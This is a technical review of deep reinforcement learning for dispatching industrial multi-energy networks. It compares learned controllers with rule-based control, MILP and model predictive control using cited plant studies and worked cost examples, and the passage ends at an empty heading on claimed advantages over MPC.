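# Deep reinforcement learning for operating hybrid industrial energy networks: what has been shown and what remains unproven

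## Industrial energy networks and how they are run today

A hybrid industrial energy network is a site's own system of energy sources, converters and stores that supplies electricity, heat, steam or cooling to production. Such a site might burn gas in an engine that produces both electricity and useful heat, add heat from a boiler, generate solar power on its roof and buy any other electricity it needs from the grid. In each time step, a person or a program must choose which units run and at what output, a task called dispatch.

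Most sites run their energy networks by fixed rules written by engineers. Researchers have proposed using deep reinforcement learning instead, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, mostly in simulation, which actions keep the total cost down. Whether this would improve on existing methods depends on the plant and on how good those methods already are.

### The equipment and how it is coupled

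*Deep reinforcement learning control architectures for industrial multi-energy systems* (Franzoso, Fambri and Badami, 2026) describes a frozen-food factory that illustrates the scale of these networks. Its electricity demand peaks at about 6.4 MW and its steam demand at about 6.8 MW, with smaller peaks for hot water (2 MW) and chilled water (under 1 MW). The largest machine is a combined heat and power (CHP) unit, an engine that produces electricity and useful heat from the same fuel. At full load it delivers 4.3 MW of electricity, 1.7 MW of steam from its exhaust and 2.5 MW of hot water from its cooling jacket. Three small gas turbines add more electricity and steam, and four 2 MW gas-fired steam generators supply the remaining steam. The factory also has 2.2 MW of solar panels, whose output depends on the weather.

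The factory buys electricity from the grid when it generates too little and sells its surplus when it generates too much. Over the year to March 2024, it paid roughly €200–250 per megawatt-hour (MWh) for the electricity it bought and earned €80–140 per MWh for what it sold, so using its own power on site was worth far more than selling it.

Other sites have a wider range of equipment. *Robust Design of Multi-Energy Systems Accounting for Mixed-Integer Operational Problems* (2026) includes heat pumps, batteries and separate stores for heat and cold. A heat pump uses electricity to raise heat from a cool source to a useful temperature. *Systematic Development of Application-Oriented Operating Strategies* (Theisinger, Frank and Weigold, 2024) models a heating plant where that source is waste heat from the cooling system, so the same machine serves two networks. A heat store, usually an insulated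 tank of hot water, lets the plant make energy at one time and use it at another, as a battery does.

Cooling can come from compression chillers, which usually run on electric motors, or absorption chillers, which run on heat (U.S. Department of Energy, *Absorption Chillers for CHP Systems*, 2017). The frozen-food factory's absorption chiller has a coefficient of performance (useful output divided by energy input) of 0.62, whereas the Department of Energy uses 4.0 for an electric chiller in a worked example. One MWh of cooling therefore takes about 1.6 MWh of heat or 0.25 MWh of electricity, so an absorption chiller makes sense mainly where the heat would otherwise be wasted. In the Department's example, a plant that vents low-pressure steam saves about $63,000 a year in electricity by switching to an absorption chiller. At part load, an absorption chiller's coefficient drops by up to 33%,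 according to *Absorption Cooling*, a data sheet from CIBSE, the British building-services engineers' institution. CIBSE suggests adding a thermal store so that the chiller can stay at full load.

All this equipment is coupled, because one machine's output changes what the others should do. Running the CHP unit for its electricity also produces heat, which displaces the boiler or feeds the absorption chiller, which in turn spares the electric chiller and lowers the demand for electricity. Parisio (2026), in *Towards Network-Aware Operation of Integrated Energy Systems*, a review of the field, describes the usual way to write this down, a coupling matrix that turns energy inputs into outputs. For a site with one CHP unit, one boiler and a grid connection it could look like this:

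$$\begin{pmatrix}\text{electricity}\\ \text{heat}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4 & 0 & 1\\ 0.4 & 0.9 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\text{gas to CHP}\\ \text{gas to boiler}\\ \text{grid electricity}\end{pmatrix}$$

The difficulty comes from the left-hand column, where gas sent to the CHP unit appears in both rows, so an operator cannot choose the heat output without also choosing the electricity output. The matrix is a simplification, since real efficiencies vary with load and pipes have limits and delays. Parisio warns that a schedule that ignores the physics of the pipes may be impossible to carry out.

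### What makes dispatch hard

Dispatch is partly a series of on/off decisions because most engines cannot run at a few per cent of their rated output. The minimum load varies widely. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CHP Reciprocating Engines* gives a typical minimum near 25% of full load, and the US building-design guide WBDG gives 40% or more for turbocharged engines. Theisinger and colleagues assume 50% for their plant. The frozen-food factory's engine runs only between 70% and 100%, so it can deliver either nothing or between about 3 MW and 4.3 MW.

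Reciprocating engines typically reach full power within three to five minutes, according to the Department of Energy, so wear is a more common obstacle to starting them than speed. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) uses as its test case a research factory in Darmstadt, where the manufacturer of the CHP units specifies a mean runtime of at least three hours. A unit started for one hour of expensive electricity may therefore have to keep running for two more hours when electricity is cheap.

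Many of the studies assume electricity tariffs that follow the day-ahead market, where the price changes through the day. In Germany, a site may also pay a charge based on the highest power it draws from the grid. *Comparative study of algorithms for optimized control of industrial energy supply systems* (Kohne, Ranzau and colleagues, 2020) includes this charge in its cost function. Because only the highest peak in the billing period counts, the cost of one time step depends on all the others in that period.

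Demand is uncertain, and production drives much of it. The frozen-food factory's hot-water use jumps early on Monday mornings, most likely because the circuits restart after the weekend. Batch plants have heat loads that come in pulses. Fuhrmann, Schirrer and Kozek (2022), in *Model-predictive energy management system for thermal batch production processes*, handle these by predicting the load while the plant runs. Lademann and colleagues caution that demand forecasts may be unreliable or may not exist.

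Operators must also ensure security of supply, which means that heat, steam, cooling and electricity reach production at the required level at all times. At the Darmstadt factory, the heating network should hold 70 °C while production runs and 55 °C when it serves only the building. A process that does not get its heat may have to stop, which is a different kind of loss from paying too much for gas. Kohne and colleagues conclude that an advanced controller must prove as robust as the classical rules before it is worth the effort of installing.

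### A two-hour example

Storage connects these difficulties because, with storage, a decision in one hour affects what is possible in the next. A small hypothetical example shows how.

Suppose a site has two identical CHP units and a boiler. In one hour, each CHP unit turns 2.5 MWh of gas into 1 MWh of electricity and 1 MWh of heat. The boiler turns 90% of its gas into heat. Gas costs €40/MWh, and the site needs 1 MWh of heat in each of two hours. Any electricity from the CHP units replaces purchases that would cost €150/MWh in hour 1 and €30/MWh in hour 2.

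Running one CHP unit for an hour uses €100 of gas. This avoids €150 of purchases in hour 1, for a net gain of €50, but only €30 in hour 2, for a net cost of €70. Boiler heat costs about €44 per MWh in either hour.

| Plan | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No store: one CHP unit, then the boiler | −€50 | €44 | about −€6 |
| Lossless 1 MWh store: both CHP units, then stored heat | −€100 | €0 | −€100 |

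Without a heat store, the second CHP unit has to stay off in hour 1, however valuable its electricity is, because the site cannot use the extra heat. Adding a store lets both units run while electricity is expensive, and the site burns no gas in hour 2. The store improves the result by about €94.

Part of that gain depends on the assumption that the site cannot discard heat. Gas engines need cooling even when nobody uses their heat, according to WBDG, so a plant may well have a radiator. It could then run both units in hour 1, discard 1 MWh of heat and still use the boiler in hour 2, for a net cost of about −€56. The store would then be worth only €44, the price of the boiler heat it replaces. Small modelling choices like this can change a reported saving considerably.

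With the store in place, a controller that looks only at the present hour would run both units in hour 1 because each earns €50, and this would be the best choice only by luck. If the price in hour 2 rises from €30 to €300 and the store must be empty at the end, running both units in hour 1 still earns €100, but running one in each hour earns €250. The best action in hour 1 is now different, although the price, demand and store in that hour are unchanged.

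The short-sighted controller can also make the opposite mistake. If electricity costs €90 in hour 1 and €30 in hour 2, running the second CHP unit in hour 1 loses €10. The controller therefore leaves it off, then pays €44 in hour 2 for boiler heat that the store could have supplied. Had the site needed no heat in hour 2, leaving the unit off would have been correct. A good decision therefore needs some estimate of what comes next, either an explicit forecast or a pattern learned from past days.

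### Levels of control

A decision like this passes through several layers of control before a valve moves. The lowest layer consists of local controllers, each of which keeps one quantity, such as the temperature of the water leaving a boiler, near a set value. Some are two-point switches, like a household thermostat. Others are PID controllers, which continuously adjust a valve or pump based on the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

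These loops usually run on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads the sensors and drives the equipment. The international standard IEC 61131 covers PLC programming. The same PLC often runs the layer above too, so the term refers to the hardware rather than a level of decision-making.

Supervisory control chooses set points and on/off states. *Framework for Implementation of Building Automation Control Programs* (Frank, Borst et al., 2024) shows how it works with local control, using the example of a heat pump between a hot and a cold network. Supervisory control uses the temperatures in the two stores to decide when to switch the heat pump on or off and what water temperature it should deliver. To start the heat pump, local control opens the valve, starts the pumps and then turns on the heat pump.

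Production planning determines what the factory makes and when, and therefore much of its energy demand. Dispatch normally takes this demand as given.

Researchers propose using learned controllers at the supervisory level. In the Darmstadt set-up, the learned controller replaces only the supervisory rules and sends commands through an interface on the PLC every three minutes. The existing local controllers still handle valve sequences and temperature loops, and the system returns to the old supervisory rules if the temperature in the buffer store leaves its permitted range. The neural network therefore does not control pumps directly, but a bad supervisory command can still run the wrong unit at the wrong time or let the store go cold.

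### Rule-based control

Kohne and colleagues report that plants almost always use classic rule-based methods, because these are simple and cheap to set up. Their baseline version uses temperatures in the hot-water store. The CHP unit starts when the top of the store falls below 72 °C and stops when the top reaches 86 °C or the bottom reaches 69 °C. The boiler starts only when the top falls below 71 °C, and an electric immersion heater only when it falls below 70 °C. These one-degree steps ensure that the unit engineers expect to be cheapest on average starts first. The gap between the start and stop temperatures, known as hysteresis, keeps a unit from switching on and off repeatedly.

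A rule like this needs a few temperature sensors and an engineer who knows the plant, but no forecast. An operator can read it and see why a unit started. However, it does not include the price of electricity. In the two-hour example, a rule that always meets heat demand with a CHP unit first would run one in each hour, for a net cost of €20 when −€100 was possible.

The frozen-food factory's rules are simpler still and follow the work shifts. The engine runs at full output during the working week, drops to 70% on weekday nights and stops at weekends and on holidays. The strategy has to be simple because staff operate the system by hand. The rules don't account for the solar panels, so the site sometimes generates more electricity than it can use.

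Better rules can achieve much of the savings available from full optimization. Theisinger and colleagues computed optimal schedules for a plant with one CHP unit and three heat pumps, then condensed them into three if/else conditions that set the order of the units by outdoor temperature. Compared with a simpler rule that favoured the CHP unit below 15 °C and the largest heat pump above it, the new rules cut operating costs by 11.9% in a simulated winter week, 37.0% in a spring week and 5.4% in a summer week. Full optimization cut them by 12.4%, 59.5% and 5.4%, respectively. The large gap in spring arose because full optimization could split the load between the CHP unit and a heat pump.

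A large saving "compared with rule-based control" may come from a good new controller or from poor rules. Here, the rule-based baseline kept starting a heat pump that was too large for the winter and summer load.

### Mixed-integer linear programming

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) treats dispatch as the problem of finding the cheapest schedule that satisfies a set of linear equations and inequalities, in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. *Grid-Compatible Flexibility from Multi-Energy Systems via Cyclic-Terminal Economic MPC* (2026) describes MILP as widely used for planning a day ahead or within the day.

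The model that Theisinger and colleagues built shows how the physical limits enter. Let $\alpha_t$ be 1 if the CHP unit is on in step $t$ and 0 if it is off, let $\beta_t$ be 1 if it starts in that step, and let $g_t$ be its gas use. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\alpha_t\, f\, G \le g_t \le \alpha_t\, G, \qquad \beta_t \ge \alpha_t-\alpha_{t-1}, \qquad q_t=\eta\, g_t-\beta_t L$$

Here $G$ is the gas use at full load, $f$ the minimum load as a fraction, $\eta$ the thermal efficiency, $q_t$ the heat output and $L$ the heat lost in a start. The left-hand condition sets gas use to zero when the unit is off and keeps it between the minimum and the maximum when the unit is on. The middle condition detects a start, and the equation on the right accounts for the heat lost in it. Another equation links the hours by setting the change in stored energy equal to the heat produced minus the heat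 used. The solver minimizes the bill for gas and electricity over all the steps.

Operators can add their own terms. For example, the model in *Emerging Paradigms in the Energy Sector* (2025) includes preference costs that have no physical meaning but steer the schedule towards one CHP unit or boiler over another.

The quality of a MILP schedule depends on its model and data. The model must be linear or piecewise linear, and many versions reduce the heating network to an energy balance. Kohne and colleagues object that this leaves out temperatures and the slow response of water and pipes. In an energy balance, a megawatt-hour of heat at 55 °C is equivalent to one at 70 °C, although a process that needs 70 °C can use only the second.

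Computing time is another limit. Two units over 24 hourly steps have $2^{48}$ possible on/off patterns, about 280 trillion. Solvers can rule out whole groups of patterns at once, but more units and finer time steps still make the search longer.

The schedule also requires future demand and prices. Researchers often supply the true values, a benchmark known as perfect foresight. Franzoso and colleagues use MILP in this way and say that the result is an upper bound, not a strategy anyone could run. The bound still shows how much there was to gain, so a controller that comes close to it has little room left to improve, at least within the same model.

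### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) makes optimization usable on a running plant. At each step the controller measures the present state, optimizes over a forecast horizon with a model of the plant, applies only the first step of the plan and then starts again with new measurements. Parisio sets out the cost that it minimizes, which in a shorter notation is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c(x_k,u_k)\;+\;V(x_N)$$

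where $x_k$ is the state of the plant in step $k$ (such as the heat in the store), $u_k$ the control action, $c$ the cost of a step, $N$ the length of the horizon and $V$ a cost attached to the final state. Without that last term or something like it, the cheapest plan tends to empty the store at the end of the horizon. The optimization inside is often a MILP. Repetition is what sets MPC apart from a schedule made once a day, because a forecast error in the morning need not spoil the afternoon.

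MPC needs a model that someone has to build and maintain, forecasts, a measurement of how much energy is in storage, and a solver that finishes in time. Its horizon also has to be long enough. Kohne and colleagues used a three-hour horizon, which is too short to plan for moving heat from the afternoon to the next morning. They also allowed the solver up to five minutes for each three-minute step, which is workable in a simulation that can wait for the answer but not in a live plant.

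Another weakness is the higher cost of switching equipment on and off. Compared with the temperature rules, energy costs fell by 13% in a small heating plant and by 3% in a larger one with cooling, but switching costs rose by 166% and 440%, respectively. The paper attributes this rise to the repeated re-planning, because each new plan tended to place a start or a stop in its first step, the only one that the plant carries out.

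Sometimes the solver finds no workable plan. When this happens, the heat network in *Operational Control of a Multi-energy District Heating System* (2025), which has a boiler, a heat pump and a store, goes back to its default rules. Ideally, the design would guarantee that a workable plan now leads to a workable plan at the next step, a property called recursive feasibility. Parisio finds that this property is generally neither analysed nor guaranteed in existing MPC schemes for these networks.

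The strongest evidence for MPC comes from a working factory. In *Experimental validation of mixed-integer Model Predictive Control for energy management*, Fallmann, Stanger and colleagues (2025) ran a food-processing plant with a MILP-based MPC for 14 days of normal operation. The MPC used the production schedule to plan 24 hours ahead, while a faster controller below it handled short disturbances. On the hot side, efficiency rose by 8% and switching fell by 36%. MPC therefore doesn't have to cause frequent switching, though two weeks at one plant provide little evidence about other seasons or sites.

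Few companies have adopted these methods so far. Theisinger and colleagues cite a survey in which practitioners named the main obstacles as complexity, doubts about performance and little direct engagement from academics. Much of the complexity lies in building a model for each plant and then solving it again every few minutes. A learned controller would avoid the repeated solving, because once trained, it only has to evaluate a neural network. In most research so far, though, training it still requires building a simulation of the plant.

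## How running the plant becomes a learning problem

In reinforcement learning, a controller receives a numerical score for the result of each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total of later scores. Before training, engineers must describe the plant as a formal decision problem, and their choices limit what the controller can learn.

### The Markov decision process

The usual description is a Markov decision process. At each time step the controller, or agent, observes a state $s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. The plant moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, $\pi$. As Ponse, Kleuker and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Energy*, explain, solving the problem means finding the policy with the highest expected return:

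$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For an industrial energy network, the elements look like this:

| Element | Typical content |
|---|---|
| State | Store temperatures, demand for heat and electricity, energy prices, which units are on, hour and weekday |
| Action | Which units run and at what output; whether a store charges or discharges |
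| Transition | How temperatures, demand and prices change by the next step |
| Reward | Revenue minus costs and penalties in that step |

The size of the state varies widely. At the frozen-food factory, Franzoso and colleagues' agent observes nine numbers: electricity demand minus solar output, three thermal demands, three energy prices, the hour and the weekday. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, Stobert, Lademann and colleagues (2025) use 36 numbers, half of them temperatures, for the central cooling system of a metal-processing plant.

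The controller can change only part of the state. In *Stochastic Optimal Control of an Industrial Power-to-Heat System*, Pilling, Bähr and Wunderlich (2025) model a steam supply with three state variables: the heat store's temperature, the wind speed and the electricity price. The action, a heat flow into or out of the store, changes only the temperature. This makes training easier, because a simulation can replay recorded prices and weather and only has to calculate how the plant responds.

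"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Engineers have to choose the state so that this is roughly true. For example, if a CHP unit must run for at least three hours once started, the state needs to include how long it has been running as well as whether it is on.

Real plants rarely meet the condition fully. Lademann and colleagues point out that water in a heat store forms layers of different temperatures, so a few sensors cannot measure exactly how much heat the store holds. They also recommend including forecasts of demand and prices in the state. Without forecasts, the controller has to rely on the hour and the weekday, which works for a regular Monday start-up but not for an unplanned production run.

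A very small problem can be solved without learning. Pilling and colleagues first solve theirs by dynamic programming, which starts at the final time step and works backwards, calculating the best action for every state. This becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. If each variable can take 50 values, three variables give 125,000 states and ten give about $10^{17}$. Reinforcement learning instead estimates good actions from the states that occur in training. Deep reinforcement learning does this with a neural network, which can generalize to similar states that did not occur in training.

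### Turning costs and limits into a reward

The reward has to express everything the operator cares about as one number. A full version for an industrial network could be

$$r_t = R_t - C^{\text{gas}}_t - C^{\text{el}}_t - C^{\text{maint}}_t - w_T\,\Delta T_t - w_S\,n_t$$

where $R_t$ is revenue from electricity sales and the three $C$ terms are the costs of gas, purchased electricity and maintenance. The last two terms are penalties. $\Delta T_t$ is the number of degrees by which a temperature lies outside its permitted range, $n_t$ is the number of units that start in that step, and $w_T$ and $w_S$ are weights that the engineers choose.

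Franzoso and colleagues include only the money terms in the reward. They can do this because, in their simulation, the grid, steam generators, boilers and compression chillers automatically cover any demand that the agent's units leave unmet. In a plant where a bad decision can let the hot-water store go cold, the reward also needs a temperature term.

The weights determine which goal the controller gives up when two conflict. Suppose keeping a CHP unit off for an hour saves €12 but lets the supply water fall 3 °C below its target. With a weight of €2 per degree, the penalty is €6, so the agent does best to leave the unit off. Above €4 per degree, the penalty exceeds the saving and the agent does best to run the unit. This kind of penalty is also the same for a shortfall of 3 °C lasting one hour as for one of 1 °C lasting three hours, although a production process might stop in the first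 case and keep running in the second.

Unlike gas, an hour of lukewarm water usually has no price. For the Darmstadt heating network, the designers therefore left the money terms in the reward unweighted and set the other weights relative to them, using the behaviour of the existing rules as a reference. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), a study of factory compressed air, uses trial runs to set its weights instead. It also applies its switching penalty only when a compressor starts more often than its manufacturer allows.

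Trial runs are useful because a heavier penalty is not always better. In a battery simulation, *Optimal Planning of Hybrid Energy Storage Systems using Curtailed Renewable Energy* (2022) varied the penalty for charging or discharging beyond the battery's limits. With a low penalty, the agent took excessively large actions that could have damaged the battery. As the penalty rose, these actions became rarer and profit at first increased, but beyond a certain point the agent became so passive that profit fell again.

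The numerical weights can also be misleading, because each term has its own scale. The reward for the data-centre controller in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) weights power use and temperature at 0.5 each, but it also divides each term by its own reference value and multiplies the temperature term by 0.005. A temperature deviation equal to its reference value therefore lowers the reward only as much as using 0.5% of maximum power.

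Even a heavy weight on temperature limits does not ensure that the controller will stay within them. Kohne and colleagues gave these limits a relatively high weight, but in the larger of their two simulated systems, temperature penalties were 682% higher than with the rule-based controller, while energy costs were 6% lower. The total, including penalties, was 56% worse. The weights alone cannot explain this result, because the agent was trained to improve that total and did badly on it, which means it had not learned the problem well enough.

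Engineers can also rank the limits instead of adding everything into one reward. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), the reward at each step depends only on the most important limit that the agent has broken. The agent can earn a positive reward only after it satisfies the energy balance and the bounds on return temperature. A large energy saving therefore cannot make up for a broken hard limit, but softer aims, such as infrequent switching, still need weights.

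Storage adds a further problem because charging a battery costs money now and the benefit comes hours later. According to *Energy Storage Arbitrage in Real-Time Markets via Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the immediate negative reward made the agent too cautious about charging during training. The paper's revised reward measures each price against the average price. If the average is €50/MWh, charging 1 MWh at €30 earns a reward of €20 instead of −€30, and discharging it at €80 earns €30 instead of €80. Leaving aside losses and discounting, the full cycle is worth €50 either way, but the revised version gives the agent a positive reward as soon as it charges at a below-average price.

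### Discounting and the use of storage

The discount factor determines how much a delayed benefit counts. Its effect depends on the length of the time step, because discounting applies once per step:

| Time step | $\gamma$ | Steps in 24 hours | Weight of a reward 24 hours away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.95 | 24 | 29% |
| 15 minutes | 0.99 | 96 | 38% |
| 15 minutes | 0.999 | 96 | 91% |
| 180 seconds | 0.99 | 480 | 0.8% |

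Franzoso and colleagues use the values in the top row, and Kohne and colleagues use those in the bottom row. With 180-second steps, there are 480 steps in a day, so a $\gamma$ of 0.99 gives almost no weight to a reward 24 hours away, even though it is higher than 0.95. To give that reward the same 29% weight that 0.95 gives it with hourly steps, $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.9974.

This matters most for storage. In one version of the earlier two-hour example, making an extra 1 MWh of heat cost €10 and later saved €44 of boiler heat. With the top row's settings, a saving that comes 24 hours later counts as about €13, so storing the heat still pays. With the bottom row's settings, it counts as about €0.35, and storage appears to lose nearly €10. The longest worthwhile delay is about 29 hours in the first case and a little over 7 hours in the second. An agent with the shorter horizon could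 still move heat from the morning to the afternoon, but it would have no reason to save this heat overnight, even in a perfectly insulated store.

A low discount factor does little harm in the frozen-food factory case. The plant model has no energy store and the reward includes no start-up cost, so what the agent does in one hour hardly affects the next. The same discount factor could be a poor choice at a site with a large heat store.

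A discount factor close to 1 also has disadvantages, because the agent must estimate the sum of rewards over thousands of steps, and many of those rewards depend on demand and prices that nobody knows yet. Lademann and colleagues note that this uncertainty favours giving more weight to immediate rewards, whereas daily price cycles and weekly demand patterns favour a longer view. The designers of the Darmstadt controller tried different discount factors in training and compared the results by undiscounted return. The paper still gives three reasons why the controller failed to exploit price swings: the low weight on future rewards, missing forecasts and the design of the reward. Maximizing the average reward per step would need no discount factor, but the paper describes this approach as largely unexplored.

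A high discount factor does not solve the problem by itself. In *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch*, Hussain, Samar and colleagues (2026) used a discount factor of 0.999 and 15-minute steps for a battery at a commercial site in Portugal. Over a year, their learned controller cost €1,284 more than having no battery. A simple optimizer that assumed each day would be like the one before achieved 99.2% of the savings possible with perfect foresight.

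The paper attributes the agent's poor performance to a lack of forecasts, too little training, and a reward that covered only the immediate cost. Unfamiliar data cannot be the reason, because the researchers tested the agent on the same year it had trained on. The objective was also correct in principle, because the return includes the higher bill that later results from missing a chance to store cheap energy. The difficulty was in learning to connect that bill with the earlier decision.

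### How the algorithms learn

Most of the algorithms make this connection through a value function, an estimate of total future reward. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. An agent with these values can choose the action with the highest value without searching through future schedules.

Q-learning estimates the values from experience. After each step, it moves the old estimate towards a target:

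$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The target combines the reward that the agent has just received with its best estimate for the next state, $s'$. Take the two-hour example with electricity at €90 and then €30, and suppose that all estimates start at zero. At first, running one CHP unit in hour 1 seems best because it costs €10, whereas running two costs €20. After trying this a few times, the agent learns that reaching hour 2 with an empty store leads to a €44 boiler bill. Once the hour 1 estimate includes this bill, discounted by $\gamma=0.95$, the value of running one unit falls to about −€52. The value of running both stays at −€20 because the full store removes the bill, so the agent now prefers to run both in hour 1.

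**DQN** (deep Q-network) uses a neural network to estimate these values. The network takes the state as input and returns one value for each available action. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but sometimes tries a random one in case it is better.
2. It stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer, which is a large memory of past steps.
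3. It draws a random batch from the buffer and calculates the target for each step. Random draws help because consecutive hours in a plant are very similar.
4. It adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the targets. The targets come from a second copy of the network, the target network, which changes more slowly. Otherwise, each adjustment would also move the target.

DQN suits a short list of discrete actions, but the list grows quickly as devices are added. Four devices with three settings each have 81 joint actions, and the 11 on/off components in the cooling system that Stobert and colleagues study have 2,048. The values of a continuous output, such as any load between 70% and 100%, cannot all be listed.

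**DDPG** (deep deterministic policy gradient) handles continuous outputs with two networks. The actor, $\mu$, takes the state and returns an action. The critic, $Q$, estimates how good that action is. For a batch of $N$ past steps, Franzoso and colleagues write the critic's target and its error as

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\,Q'\big(s_{i+1},\mu'(s_{i+1})\big),\qquad L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\big(y_i-Q(s_i,a_i)\big)^2$$

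where the primes mark the target networks. Training reduces the critic's error, then changes the actor in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. If the critic indicates that slightly more engine output would be better in a given state, the actor's output for that state moves up slightly. Finally, the target networks move a small part of the way, 0.1% in this study, towards the main ones. Random noise added to the actor's output provides exploration during training.

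The actor's improvement depends on how accurate the critic's estimates are. If the critic overestimates the value of an unusual action, the actor will learn to favour it. **TD3** (twin delayed DDPG) reduces this risk by training two critics and using the lower of their estimates in the target. It also updates the actor less often than the critics and adds a little noise to the target action, so that the actor cannot exploit a critic's error over a narrow range of actions.

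**SAC** (soft actor-critic) also trains an actor and critics from a replay buffer, but its actor returns a probability distribution over actions. In the notation that Hussain and colleagues use, the objective becomes

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(r_t+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is high when the policy spreads its choices widely, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this entropy bonus. The bonus keeps the agent exploring instead of settling too early on one action. After training, engineers can remove the randomness and apply the policy's central choice, as in the battery study.

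**PPO** (proximal policy optimization) takes a different approach. It learns only from recent steps made with the current policy, and it limits how much the policy can change in each update. Kohne and colleagues describe the loop. Four copies of the simulated plant run in parallel under the current policy. The algorithm then calculates each action's advantage, $\hat A_t$, which measures how much better the result was than the critic expected. It goes through the new data several times in small batches, makes good actions more probable and bad ones less so, and then collects fresh data. The limit on the change comes from the quantity that PPO maximizes:

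$$\min\Big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\Big)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the value in this study, raising the probability of a good action from 10% to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further does not improve it more. This limits how much one lucky hour in the simulation can change the policy. The trade-off is that PPO discards its data after each round and usually needs more simulated steps than methods with a replay buffer.

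| Algorithm | What the networks learn | Replay buffer | Action type it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | A value for each listed action | Yes | Discrete |
| DDPG, TD3 | One action for each state, and the value of actions | Yes | Continuous |
| SAC | A distribution over actions, and the value of actions | Yes | Continuous, with discrete variants |
| PPO | A distribution over actions, and the value of states | No | Discrete, continuous or a mixture |

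The choice of algorithm may matter less than how the problem is described. Franzoso and colleagues tested DDPG and SAC on the frozen-food factory. DDPG did slightly better, but both led to the same conclusions about how to arrange the agents.

### Combining on/off decisions with continuous outputs

Energy networks need both on/off and continuous actions. Neither type alone properly describes an engine with a minimum load, such as the one at the frozen-food factory. There are several ways to deal with this.

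The simplest approach is to discretize, or replace the continuous range with a few fixed settings. The Darmstadt controller, for example, sets each heat producer to off or to one of two temperature set points. This makes the problem smaller and the behaviour steadier, but the controller cannot choose a setting in between, even if that would be best.

Franzoso and colleagues instead keep a continuous action and apply a threshold. The actor returns a number between −1 and 1, which the program converts into a load between 60% and 100%. The engine is off at any value below 70%, which corresponds to outputs below −0.5 if the conversion is linear. The method works with standard DDPG and keeps the engine at or above its minimum load whenever it runs. However, a tiny change in the network's output at the threshold switches about 3 MW of electricity on or off. Well below the threshold, a small change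 has no effect, which gives the actor little information about how to improve. The method worked well at this plant, but Franzoso and colleagues warn that other settings would need their own tests.

Hybrid-action methods represent the two decisions separately. *A Novel Hybrid-Action-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Energy Management* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) extends the deep Q-network in this way. In parameterized methods of this type, an actor outputs a continuous setting for each operating mode, and a critic then compares the modes with those settings. The paper uses double value estimates to avoid the overestimation that also affects DDPG.

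Kirsch, Sgadari and colleagues (2026) describe a heating-network controller in *Differentiable Hybrid-Action Neural Feedback Control for District Heating Networks*. One branch of its neural network selects the mode, and another gives a set point for each mode. A final layer passes on only the set point for the selected mode. Each set point already lies within the limits for its mode, so the equipment always receives a permissible command.

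Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, this controller's training calculates how the cost over a whole simulated run would change with each weight in its neural network. This requires a plant model that the computer can differentiate. An on/off choice has no useful derivative, so training uses the actual choice to run the simulation and a smooth approximation to calculate the changes. In a simulation of an Italian heating network, the controller cut operating costs by 30% compared with industrial rules. Adding random noise to the mode selection during training reduced switching by a factor of about ten at a similar cost. The test simulation differed from the training model, which makes the result more informative than a test on the same model.

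Masking removes actions that are forbidden in the present state. For example, a CHP unit has run for one hour of its three-hour minimum, and the policy gives a 50% probability to switching it off, 30% to the lower setting and 20% to the higher one. The mask sets the first probability to zero and rescales the others to 60% and 40%. The unit stays on, and the agent doesn't spend training time learning that it must. A penalty only lowers the reward for stopping early and doesn't prevent it.

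Masks work for rules that a program can check immediately, such as a minimum runtime. Preventing an action that would leave the heat store too cold in two hours requires a prediction or a separate safety layer, because the outcome depends on future demand and the plant's response.

### One agent or several

A single agent can in principle coordinate the whole plant, but each added device increases the number of possible states and actions. Engineers can instead divide the task. Franzoso and colleagues compare three arrangements for controlling the engine, the three small turbines and the afterburner, which burns extra gas in the turbines' exhaust to make more steam.

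In the single-agent version, one policy returns five outputs, one for each device. In the independent version, one agent runs the engine and another runs the turbines and the afterburner. Both train at the same time and receive the same reward, the operating result of the whole plant. Each agent has a smaller task, but the two have to coordinate. If both increase output to meet the same steam demand, the plant produces too much steam, and the shared reward does not show which agent should have produced less. Each agent also has to learn while the other's behaviour keeps changing.

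In the leader–follower version, the engine agent acts first because its decisions affect cost the most. The turbine agent then observes that action, along with the net electricity demand, the steam demand, the hour and the weekday. It does not receive energy prices, although the engine agent's action may indirectly carry some information about them. Because the engine agent acts before the turbine agent responds, it has to learn what that response is likely to be.

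The yearly costs of the three arrangements differed by less than 1%. But the plant has only five controlled devices, which is too few to show whether dividing the task becomes necessary at larger sites.

### Claimed advantages over model predictive control

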